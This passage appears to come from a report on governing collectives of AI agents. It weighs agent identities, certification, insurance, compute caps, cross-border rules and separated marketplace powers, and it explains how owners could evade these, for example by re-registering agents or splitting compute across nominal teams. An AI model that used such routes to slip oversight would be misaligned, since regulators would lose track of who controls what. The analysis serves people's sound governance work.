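| Measure | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
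| Identities tied to legal owners | Companies can register agents in their own login systems; Mastercard's Agent Pay shows merchants and banks that an agent made a purchase | An identity for every agent that strangers can trace to a responsible owner |
| Certification | AIUC-1, a private standard, requires a log of agents' actions; EU rules for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 | Certificates for how agents behave as a group |
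| Insurance | Some insurers cover losses from AI errors | Cover priced to the risk of a whole collective |
| Limits on accumulated computing power | Owners' budgets and cloud providers' quotas | A legal limit on what a group of agents may control |
| International coordination | Common rules within the EU; a scientific report on AI safety backed by more than 30 countries | Binding rules for agents that work across borders |

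Tomašev and colleagues expect layers of defense to work well if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. These five measures don't meet that condition, because most depend on reliable identities. An owner who can easily register new agents can replace one that loses its certificate, hide a history of insurance claims and spread computing power over many names.

Limits on computing power would be hard to enforce even if every owner identified themselves honestly. Suppose no owner may control more than 1,000 processors. Five owners with 900 each obey the limit, but if their agents work together, the group has 4,500. A regulator would have to decide when separately owned agents count as one group. Competition authorities face the same problem when they investigate companies that coordinate their prices.

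Insurers have difficulty covering collectives because similar agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, usually between 4 and 17, so a reserve of €20 million is normally enough. If all the firms use one model and the only danger is a flaw that affects them all, the average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one. It would need a far larger reserve, or customers that use different models.

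Without coordination between countries, a company could run its agents wherever the rules are weakest, and clients who can't judge safety might choose it for its lower prices. Reid and colleagues cite aviation as a precedent for shared rules. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators but is routine because an international organization sets common standards. But an aircraft has to land where officials can inspect it, whereas an agent can serve clients in Singapore from a computer anywhere.

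### Governing the shared environment

Rules for individual agents also leave careful agents at a disadvantage. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, fewer captains may turn back. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved AI agents to face the same problem when they meet agents with different values or none. Even a group of entirely aligned agents might not act as an aligned whole. Bariach and Law therefore want people to work as seriously on the conditions under which agents interact as on the agents themselves.

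The harbor could, for example, close its fish market on days with a whale warning. The ten boats would then earn nothing from their catch, and no captain would lose by turning back. But a false warning would cost all hundred boats a day's income, and whoever issued the warnings could issue a false one to hurt a rival. A marketplace that can pause all trading has a similar power over its members.

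Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of only a few agents, perhaps fewer than ten. The firm's twelve agents would exceed that number, as would the 1,000 that proved Fermat's Last Theorem under a classifier and a gateway. An owner could avoid such a ban by registering four supposedly separate teams of three and letting them exchange messages.

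Bariach and Law compare the agents' situation to the lawless "state of nature" described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape it only by giving up some freedom to a sovereign. But Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central oversight of a large agent network is possible, partly because it is hard to establish who is responsible for what. Baronchelli thinks that, more likely than a single sovereign, a few platforms will each tightly control their own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do.

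People also need a way to find out that they have grounds for complaint. Baronchelli cites an Anthropic experiment from December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 with a weaker model as the agent and $65 with a stronger one. Employees with the weaker model got worse deals but did not notice, rating their deals about as fair as the others rated theirs. A regulator could look for such differences by having several agents negotiate the same sale.

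In the firm's marketplace, one company could run the trading while another kept the logs, a regulator investigated abuses, and an independent arbitrator heard appeals. Emergencies would still require one body that can act immediately, so the members could let the marketplace suspend any agent for up to 24 hours, or longer if the arbitrator agreed. If the marketplace suspended the firm's agents by mistake, or to help a competitor, the firm would lose at most a day's trade before someone else reviewed the decision.
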